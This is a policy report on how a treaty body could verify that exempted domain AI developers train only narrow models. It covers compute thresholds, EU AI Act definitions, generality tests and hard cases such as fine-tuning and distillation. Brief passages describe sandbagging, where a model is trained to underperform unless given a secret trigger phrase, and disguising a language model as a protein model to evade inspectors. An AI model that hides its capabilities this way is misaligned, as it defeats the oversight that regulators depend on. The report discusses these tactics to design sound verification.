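# Verifying that exempted domain AI developers remain narrow

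## Why a treaty would exempt domain AI developers

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international treaty to stop companies and governments from training the most powerful general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many unrelated tasks. The researchers fear that future versions could escape human control or help people build weapons. Many uses of AI have little to do with those fears. A model that predicts how proteins fold, reads medical scans or forecasts the weather serves one field, and the proposals would let drug firms, startups and university groups keep training such domain models.

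The treaty body, the international agency that administers the agreement, would then have to verify that each exempted developer trains only narrow models, and satisfy every member state that this is so. A narrow model lacks general-purpose capability but may still be dangerous. For example, a model that can design nerve agents and do nothing else is narrow.

### Training, fine-tuning and compute

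An AI model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce that error. The first and longest round of training for a language model, called pre-training, uses a vast collection of text and gives the model its general abilities. A developer can then train this base model further on a smaller, more specialised collection. This step, called fine-tuning, usually takes far less computing than pre-training. Some companies publish the parameters of their models for anyone to download and modify. A small laboratory can start from one of these open-weight models and gain abilities it could never have paid to create.

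Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where each addition or multiplication of two numbers counts as one. The total is the number of chips times the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the software uses, and the running time. The common reference for speed is the H100, an NVIDIA AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Any mixture of chips with the combined speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

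*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It includes a calculation of how fast a small cluster of 16 H100s can compute. The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does about twice as fast as 16-bit, and software that uses half of the chips' capacity. The two factors cancel, so each chip again delivers about 990 trillion operations a second and the cluster about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

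Suppose a fictional drug company has 1,000 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $31 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use. The company trains a protein model from scratch to predict which candidate molecules will bind to a target. It also downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on laboratory reports and published papers so that its chemists can question it in plain English. The protein model is narrow on any ordinary reading. The language model was general-purpose when the company downloaded it, and a few weeks of fine-tuning on chemistry may not remove its ability to write software or plan an advertising campaign. On the assumptions above, the company's cluster passes 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and 10^24 in twelve days.

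### Proposals for a frontier monopoly

Under a frontier monopoly, only one joint international project may train the most capable general-purpose models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a strict version, in which a consortium working in a single, highly secure facility would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid everyone else to run training above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies, which rent computing to almost all AI developers, would block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs on their machines.

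Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, would be unaffected. The consortium itself would begin with narrow scientific systems like the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and move to general-purpose ones only once its researchers judged their systems safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify enforcement rules, however, and the only limit they set is a compute cap that applies to every kind of model. The cap would therefore ban a very large medical model but allow a general-purpose model trained with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP.

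They were fairly relaxed about that second case because, they argued, models below the frontier act under human supervision and people can largely control them. That argument is weaker three years later. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend held from 2023 to 2026, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now reach a level of capability that took about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. That is more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty.

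The research organisation Forethought gives more institutional detail in two notes published as unfinished work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty modelled on Intelsat, the body that states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban all frontier training outside the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Countries that stayed out but gave up frontier training would still get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity. The monopoly is mainly meant to give the project more time. A developer without rivals can pause for some months when progress becomes very fast, develop safer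 uses first, and more easily protect its model from theft.

A companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, cuts the monopoly down to a smaller target. A training run would belong to the international project only if it met two conditions together:

- it uses more than a threshold amount of FLOP, which the note leaves unspecified;
- it aims at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

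Forethought stresses AI research because it expects progress to speed up sharply once AI can do all the work of improving AI. Governments would then have little time to respond to what followed. A cancer-screening model would not contribute to that speed-up, so it would stay legal whatever its size. AI for forecasting or policy analysis would also stay legal, and Forethought wants governments to subsidise it because it might help people cope with the other effects of AI progress. There is also a political motive, since companies outside the project could still do advanced work and profit from it, and countries outside it would have less reason to build rival programmes.

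The MAGIC paper counts a model's narrowness in its favour, but narrowness alone is not enough for an exemption under Forethought's test. The pathogen clause matters for the drug company because under it, a large protein model built to design more transmissible viruses would belong to the monopoly.

Forethought argues that a rule about aims could be enforced because the threshold would be high and the runs above it so expensive that the rule would bind only a handful of actors. Officials from the international project could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or work inside the company as supervisors. Companies would have little reason to cheat, since employees might report them, the penalties could include prison, and they could make a great deal of money from permitted AI. The law would not need a perfect definition of the forbidden capabilities, just as fraud law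 does not list every way to commit fraud. This is a reasonable case for ten or twenty large companies. Forethought also offers a choice between requiring permission for every run above the threshold and making only the dangerous kind illegal, and concedes that the second is riskier.

### MIRI's halt and its carve-outs

Scher and colleagues want no joint project for now. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, is a halt that might last decades. An internationally monitored development project appears only among the conditions under which states might later lift the halt. They think nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, and that an international body would know no better than a company. But they too have to specify which training may continue, and they do so with numerical limits. The table shows these limits and how long two clusters would need to reach them,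 under the assumptions already described.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s | The drug company's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 28 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days |

Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other training after a model's pre-training, as well as all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues limited post-training because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those are open-weight. Inspectors cannot recall models that thousands of people have copied, but a treaty can limit how much anyone modifies them. So the drug company may fine-tune its language model, up to a limit that its own hardware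 would reach in a little over a day.

The draft treats capability limits as preferable, but it limits compute because no one can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. It also requires developers who switch to a lower-precision number format to still count every operation in full, so that they can't use the switch to get around the limit.

A separate rule requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own. The drug company has more than sixty times that much computing power, so its chips would be monitored even if it never trained anything above 10^22 FLOP.

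Two articles of the draft treaty leave room for domain developers. Article IV(4) allows the treaty body, the Coalition Technical Body, to authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could each veto a carve-out. Article VIII, which restricts research, targets methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and work that would undermine verification. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the applications the article leaves open.

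This looks generous for the protein model, but the language model is harder to classify. A chemist's assistant inside a drug company might count as medical technology, scientific discovery, or a general-purpose model supplied with chemistry reference material. Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, but "medical technology" and "narrow" are not among them. In practice, the director-general would decide case by case.

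### Why purpose is hard to check

Compute leaves physical traces. Chips take up floor space, draw power and come from a seller, and a run of a given size takes a known time on a known machine. The purpose of a run leaves far fewer traces. Training a protein model and training a language model consist largely of the same matrix arithmetic on the same chips, and the FLOP count is the same whether the data are amino-acid sequences or Python code. Forethought makes the rule depend on what a run is "aiming at", so the treaty body would have to establish the developer's intention. A firm can misstate its intention or change it, and it can also drift, as when a team that wants a better chemistry assistant adds general scientific text, then code, then practice at planning experiments. Inspectors might instead test the finished model, which is a separate question.

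The number of developers makes this much worse. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power for a state-of-the-art model in 2023. A treaty body could know 30 organisations well, but it could not put a resident supervisor in every university laboratory that owns a few dozen chips, and it would struggle even to find them all. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 chips, the size of the drug company's cluster, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

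A high threshold therefore keeps the list of suspects short, which is why Forethought's enforcement argument works as far as it does. But it also misses fine-tuning. Forethought lists two unsolved risks, one of which is that third parties could fine-tune permitted models into prohibited ones. The drug company is such a third party. Its run is too small to register under a high threshold, and it starts from a model that somebody else spent a fortune to train. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also make the treaty body oversee thousands of honest chemists, astronomers and startups, whose work is the reason for having an exemption. With either threshold, the treaty body still needs to look at what small developers are doing.

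### Where the talks stand

Governments are far from agreeing to such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The United States and China first held official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in the subject until spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems, renewed officials' interest.

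At a summit in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to continue talking. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification mechanism and no comprehensive governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda with no cap on training. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and set up the alert channel.

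That meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Earlier that day Trump told the summit's leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. After the meeting Bessent announced one substantive result, an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also describes new American restrictions from the same week on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

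Proposals continue to appear regardless. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the eve of Trump's speech, argued that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. MIRI imagines governments reaching a full treaty in three stages. They would first make joint promises and track chips domestically, then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and finally negotiate verifiable limits on training. The incident channel is part of the second stage, and exemptions for developers would become a practical matter in the third.

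## What makes a model narrow, and how it can be tested

A treaty that exempts domain models needs a definition of "narrow" that inspectors can apply to a particular model and that rival governments will apply in the same way. MIRI's draft does not define the word, and Forethought's rule depends on what a developer intends. The four obvious criteria are the developer's declared purpose for the model, the data it learned from and the output it produces, what it can do in tests, and whether the developer used too little compute to train anything broader.

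### Four definitions

A developer's declared purpose is the easiest evidence to collect. The drug company files a statement that its protein model predicts which molecules will bind to a target, and an inspector compares the statement with evidence that would be hard to fake, such as the project budget, the people on the team, the internal test results and the product on sale. A weather company that scores its unfinished models on programming problems would have to explain why. But a declared purpose describes what the developer intends, and the same parameters can serve many purposes. The drug company sincerely intends its language model for chemistry, and the model can still write software.

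A model can be defined as narrow by its training data and the type of output it produces. Output is easier to check, because a model's final layer fixes the symbols it can produce. A protein language model, which learns patterns in amino-acid sequences, chooses among about 20 amino acids and a few special markers, and an inspector could read that from the model file in minutes. Training data are harder to check, because the finished parameters contain no readable list of what the developer used. The definition is also hard to apply to text, since chemistry papers are domain data but also teach a model English.

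Measured capability is the criterion closest to what the treaty is meant to limit. Inspectors would give the model tasks from many fields and see how well it does. However, they could identify a prohibited model this way only after it had been built. A developer may also be able to hide what the model can do.

Compute can be used as a test before a model is trained, and inspectors can check it against chips, electricity and time. Several works defend it as a proxy for capability. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), points to scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and the size of its errors, and to the tendency of models with smaller errors to be more capable. That relationship holds within one type of model, so it cannot be used to compare a large weather model with a small language model, and the language model is the more general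 one.

### The European Union's test

The nearest thing to a legal test in force comes from the European Union's AI Act, which places documentation and copyright duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act defines such a model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned this into something that a company can check. The Commission thought a precise list of tasks and capabilities unworkable, so it combined compute with output type. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if both of these hold:

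- the developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it;
- it can generate language, as text or as speech, or can turn text into images or video.

Computer code counts as text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Its case for images and video is weaker, and it concedes that image and video models usually have a narrower range of uses.

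The compute figure comes from estimates for eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Training a typical language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it reads. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest of the eight estimates was 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The consultation draft set a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold because its original examples below 10^23 were models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A treaty body could not use that reasoning, because universities and non-profits are among the developers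 it would have to watch. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but under a treaty those models would matter as much as any others.

A model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose. The Commission gives examples of models that are not general-purpose even though they were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model for weather or other physical systems is not general-purpose because it generates neither language nor pictures from text, and the same is true of a model that plays chess or video games. A speech-transcription model generates text, so it meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission applies the same reasoning to models that read text aloud, compose songs from lyrics or produce sound effects. It also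 exempts image models that can only sharpen or repair pictures competently.

Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The one small language model among the examples, at 10^22 FLOP, is outside the rules partly because the Commission assumes it cannot do this.

None of the guidelines' examples comes from biology. By the logic of the weather example, a protein model of any size would be out of scope. The guidelines do not settle whether a long string of DNA letters is "text", but their reason for singling out language suggests that it isn't, because DNA letters can't be used to discuss a wide range of subjects.

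These rules appear to be stable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the same figures in April 2026, with the warning that the criterion is "not an absolute rule", and the amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed after the guidelines would not change the definition. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

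For a treaty, the main gap is that the company makes the first judgement. A firm with a large transcription model decides for itself that the model can only transcribe. The Commission is stricter about models above 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, and must prove their case if they want to avoid the label. It advises providers contesting the label to send details of the model's architecture, size, training data, input and output types, and test results. A treaty could set a much lower threshold, above which domain developers, rather than inspectors, would carry the burden of proving whether a model is narrow.

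### Measuring generality

The Commission did not ask for test results from the start. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, its draft guidelines described benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to score models, as "too immature" to classify models reliably. Under the final version, the Commission may use them later.

The most developed proposal comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. From an earlier list of 14 abilities they choose four as the core of generality:

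- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The researchers argue that averaging a model's scores on popular benchmarks would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a guesser gets right. They instead use ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability every question demands. A question about a train timetable, for example, might demand a lot of searching and very little arithmetic. To score a model on one ability, the researchers set aside questions that demand more of any other ability. The model's score is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time on the remaining questions. To measure generality, they either average the four scores or count how many abilities pass a set threshold.

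Burden and colleagues applied this to 15 language models, and the results suggest that a treaty body would have to set its own threshold. They tried cut-offs between 3 and 4.5 and suggest that 4.0 fits an intuitive idea of a general-purpose model, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o. But their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, so under a strict cut-off of 4.0 it would not count as general-purpose. Neither would a Llama model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, which scores 3.73. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the model family behind the first public version of ChatGPT, scores 2.30 and would fall short even at 3.0, although people used it for letters, homework and code. These results partly reflect the scale, which Burden and colleagues propose to calibrate so that only one person in 10,000 could answer a question at level 4. That may be a sensible bar for deciding which models face European paperwork requirements,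 but it is far too high for a treaty body that needs to know whether a supposed chemistry model can do unrelated work at all.

Before asking any questions, Burden and colleagues exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether spoken, written or given as worked examples. A treaty body could use this step for much of its sorting. Inspectors cannot ask a weather model for a summary of a lease, for example, so they could exclude it without running a battery of tests. Burden and colleagues tested only language models, and nobody knows how well the scoring would work for mixed biological models, which are the hardest to classify.

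A treaty body could use a simpler set of tests for those. Inspectors would take tasks from fields that the developer has no reason to train for, such as correcting a short program, summarising a court judgment, planning a delivery route and solving a logic puzzle. They would give the model the tools it uses in practice, since Burden and colleagues point out that web search or a calculator can greatly extend what a model can do. They would then check whether the model does clearly better than guessing. The tasks would have to change often, because developers can train on questions that leak. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend updating their own method for spotting highly capable models every six months.

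A good result is strong evidence of generality. If a model corrects 40 unfamiliar programs without help, it can correct programs, unless the questions leaked or a person secretly supplied the answers. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the inspector may have phrased the tasks badly, used the wrong input format or left out a tool. The developer may also have made the model underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, for example by training it to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

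When a developer may be cheating, a high score on the battery is much stronger evidence than a low one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a model declared as narrow is really general-purpose, that a determined cheat can hide generality from the battery 40% of the time, and that narrow models always score low. After a high score, inspectors can be almost certain that the model is general. After a low score, the chance that it is general falls only from 5% to about 2%. If the developer is not trying to hide anything and the battery misses generality only 1% of the time, the same low score reduces the chance to about one in 2,000. So a low score is reassuring mainly when inspectors already have reason to trust the developer.

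Inspectors can run the tests themselves on a copy of the model, with questions the developer has never seen. They can also fine-tune the copy briefly on a few tasks outside its domain. A model with hidden general abilities should improve much faster than one that never had them. This requires access to the model's parameters, which drug companies will be reluctant to give.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to five kinds of model that exempted developers are likely to build.

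| Model | Declared purpose | Data and output | Measured capability | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein language model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Depends on size |
| DNA model | Narrow | Narrow | Broad, but only within biology | Depends on size |
| Biology model joined to a language model | Narrow | General | Probably general | Depends on whether the language model's training counts |
| Open-weight language model fine-tuned for one field | Narrow | General | Usually general | Narrow if only the fine-tuning counts |
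| Small language model trained on a general model's answers | Narrow | General | Depends on the answers | Usually narrow |

Declared purpose approves everything, which makes it useless as a sole test. The protein model causes trouble only for a pure compute rule.

A DNA model is harder to classify. One such model might predict which mutations damage a gene, find where genes begin, and propose sequences for new proteins. Biologists would call that a wide range of tasks. Burden and colleagues observe that the meaning of "wide range" depends on what counts as a task, and a treaty would have to define this explicitly. The DNA model is narrow if the tasks must come from unrelated fields, but if variety within a field is enough, much of computational biology becomes general-purpose and the exemption no longer serves its purpose.

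Laboratories increasingly want to question biological models in plain English. One way is to attach a protein model to an existing language model. The protein model converts a sequence into a list of numbers, and a small connecting layer translates those numbers into a form the language model accepts, so that a chemist can type a question about the sequence. The developer may have trained only the connecting layer, using very little compute, but the combined system retains everything the language model could do. When the Commission assesses whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer merged or started from. A treaty that counted compute this way would close the loophole, but it would also push many small laboratories over the threshold, because almost all of them start from somebody else's model.

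The drug company's fine-tuned language model raises the same difficulty. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, which would take twelve days on the company's cluster. MIRI's draft would ban fine-tuning beyond a tenth of that amount. The Commission expects few modifications to reach its threshold at present. The EU rule only determines who has to write the documentation, and a model fine-tuned with slightly less compute than the threshold is as general-purpose as it was before.

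Fine-tuning on chemistry may weaken some unrelated skills, but a developer can avoid that. A common method leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters beside it, so removing them restores the original model. The drug company therefore has a general-purpose model, as does everyone else who downloaded the same file. Asking whether the company's training made the model better at things outside chemistry is more useful than asking whether the company has a general-purpose model.

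That suggests a comparative test, in which inspectors run the base model and the fine-tuned version on the same tasks outside the exempted domain. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined a similar problem for the Joint Research Centre, that of deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. They describe measuring the change in abilities directly or inferring it from the compute and data used in the modification, and they stress that it is hard to set a threshold for either. A treaty body would soon face the same difficulty, because training a model to reason through chemistry problems could plausibly improve its mathematics as well, and an honest company could then fail the test. Some margin for accidental gains seems unavoidable, and a dishonest company would use it to improve general abilities on purpose.

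The small model in the last row learns by distillation, which means it is trained to imitate a large general model's answers to many questions. Most of the compute goes into training the large model. The EU guidelines let a developer leave out that compute, even when assessing the 10^25 threshold. For that threshold, the developer does have to count the compute used to generate private training data, including answers it discards, but not the compute used to generate data that anyone can access.

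In Burden and colleagues' table, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters averaged 4.13, above GPT-4o, and one with 1.5 billion scored 2.85, better than an ordinary Llama model more than seven times its size. Both started from base models that already had general abilities, so the scores do not isolate what distillation added, but they do show that size and compute are poor indicators of how general a distilled model is. If a university trains its small model from scratch on chemistry answers alone, the result could be fairly narrow, and the best evidence of that would be the list of questions it asked the large model.

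### "Trained only on domain data, therefore narrow"

Many exempted developers will defend themselves with one argument. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

- The developer trained the model only on data from one field.
- A model gets its abilities only from its training data.
- Data from one field teach only the abilities of that field.
- Therefore the model is narrow.

An inspector needs records to check the claim that the data came from one field, because the contents of the files are not conclusive. Burden and colleagues note that models turn every kind of data into binary strings, so they can learn from anything that a computer can store. A dishonest developer could therefore spell English in amino acids. The 20 amino-acid letters give 160,000 four-letter combinations, enough to assign one to every token in many language models' vocabularies. The model would then read and write what looked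 like proteins. This trick would fool an official who checked only the file type, but it would probably fail if a biologist compared the sequences with public databases, because the sequences would resemble nothing in nature.

In most of the hard cases, a model's abilities don't come only from its training data. A fine-tuned model also inherits abilities from its starting parameters, and a distilled model inherits some from the model that generated its training examples. Tools add more when the model is in use. A developer could truthfully report that every document in its own training run was about oncology and still have a model that can draft a lawsuit.

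Whether a model trained on one field's data learns only that field depends on the kind of data. This is very plausible for temperature readings or protein sequences. It is doubtful for text, because papers on oncology also contain grammar, arithmetic, statistics and arguments about cause and effect. The small size of one field's literature may limit how much general ability a model gains. Training a billion-parameter model once on 30 billion tokens uses only about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, hundreds of times less than the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. But a developer can reuse a small collection. One of the Commission's eight reference models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, and so passed the threshold. Researchers would have to test how general a model becomes after that much repetition on a single subject.

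A model is almost certainly narrow if it starts from random parameters, learns only from measurements such as sequences, scans or weather readings and not from another model, and can produce only the same kinds of data. A treaty body could reasonably presume that such a model is narrow, whatever its size. This would free many biologists and climate scientists from capability tests. Developers whose models read or write ordinary language would still have to pass the tests, and their results would be harder to interpret.

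### Narrow does not mean harmless

A model can meet every definition of narrow and still help someone kill people. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery firm, reported that they had changed the scoring in their molecule-generating software to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the software generated some 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them, and synthesis is a serious obstacle to misuse. But the software was a typical domain tool and would have failed every question in a test of generality.

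Assessments of biological design tools, the models that propose new proteins, genes or genomes, have become more worried but not alarmist. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that such tools could help to design toxins and modify existing pathogens, but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable data was lacking. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used DNA models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. The researchers had started from a well-studied natural virus, and the models' developers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the National Academies' conclusion, but makes it seem less likely to last.

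Also in 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe rated the misuse risk of 57 leading biological AI tools. They placed 13 in the most serious category, and most of those were fully open for anyone to download. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment that many governments support, also highlighted how few biological tools have any safeguards.

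A rule based on generality can miss dangerous narrow models. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a virus-design tool could not fall into that category however dangerous it was. A rule based on generality could also cover models that pose little danger, such as a small general-purpose chatbot that writes mediocre emails.

A treaty would need a separate rule for dangerous domain models, such as Forethought's clause on engineered pathogens, and separate inspections to enforce it. A narrowness test uses tasks from outside the developer's field, and an honest developer hopes its model will do badly on them. Testing for danger requires tasks from inside the field, where the model is meant to do well and whether an answer is useful or lethal may depend on which protein the user asked about. The inspectors would have to be specialists in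 biology or chemistry, and they would need to keep some of their questions secret, because a good list of dangerous questions would help a weapon-maker.

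## How many developers would be exempt, and what their computers could train

Every test takes inspectors' time, so the treaty body's workload depends on how many exempted developers there are and how quickly each could train a prohibited model. No public body keeps a list of domain developers. The closest substitutes are databases of published models, and the most thorough of these cover biology.

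### Counting models and developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, searched the scientific literature for biological models released since September 2024 and found 1,196. It started from roughly 34,000 search results, used language models to discard irrelevant papers, and reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand. Universities built the vast majority of the published models, though companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable ones. The United States and China together account for most of the total.

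The other large count comes from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) found 1,131 tools in 76 countries and rated 57 of them, from 24 countries, for misuse. The two lists must overlap, because they cover nearly the same categories and some of the same years, but it is unclear by how much. Together they contain between 1,200 and 2,300 different models.

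Neither list counts developers, because a laboratory may publish several models or publish one jointly with others. Epoch knows the institution and country behind only about 72% of its entries. It also left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually. The biggest gap is in the drug industry, because Epoch knows little about the models that pharmaceutical and biotech companies build for their own use. The database also includes general-purpose language models and software agents that help with biology research, which don't belong on a list of exempted developers.

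Developers made 253 of the models in Epoch's data by fine-tuning an existing model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2, a family of protein language models. This overlap would reduce the inspectors' work, because they could examine ESM-2 once and know the starting point of all 58.

Startups are harder to count. Industry directories list several hundred AI drug-discovery companies, but some of these only use models bought from a supplier, and the directories may omit young firms that have published nothing. Joint training makes the count even less certain. The American drug company Eli Lilly runs a platform called TuneLab that gives smaller biotech firms access to models trained on Lilly's data. According to R&D World's *Eli Lilly launches LillyPod, pharma's most powerful supercomputer*, the platform uses federated learning, in which several firms improve a shared model while each keeps its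 own data private. A treaty would have to specify whether ten firms that train one model this way count as ten developers or one.

Biology is only one of the exempted fields. Medical imaging, weather, materials science, fraud detection and self-driving vehicles have their own developers, and few of them would appear in either list. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, most of them for radiology. A reasonable working figure is a few thousand exempted developers worldwide, most of them academic groups, but this is a guess from partial lists. The lists of biological tools may improve. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned website that would eventually find new tools by automated search, and notes that no global observatory does this now.

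### How much compute domain models use

Most of these developers would never come near a compute threshold. The models in Epoch's database typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training a protein model with a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. The table shows some of the best-known domain models, which are much larger than average.

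| Model | Field | Approximate training FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather | 6 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| Boltz-2 | Protein structure and drug binding | 10^22 to 10^23 | Probably needs approval |
| AlphaFold 3 | Structure of proteins and other molecules | 4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| xTrimo, 100 billion parameters | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
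| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
| Drug companies' own models, 2026 | Chemistry, biology, clinical data | Not public | Unknown |

Only the ESM3 figure comes from the developer. The estimates for Evo 2 and xTrimo are parameters times tokens times six, the rule of thumb behind the European Commission's threshold. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The estimates for AlphaFold 3 and GraphCast are chips times speed times time, assuming that the software used 30% of the chips' capacity. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for about 20 days. At full capacity, the total would be 1.4 × 10^23 for AlphaFold 3 and about 2 × 10^22 for GraphCast, which would put GraphCast above the reporting threshold. The figure for Boltz-2, an open model in the style of AlphaFold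 3, is the least certain. Its range is based on its predecessor, Boltz-1, which needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time.

The startup EvolutionaryScale built ESM3, and the non-profit Arc Institute led the work on Evo 2. An exemption is meant to protect developers like these, but both would need a carve-out. Under the draft's limit on further training, the Arc Institute could increase Evo 2's training compute by less than 5% before needing special permission.

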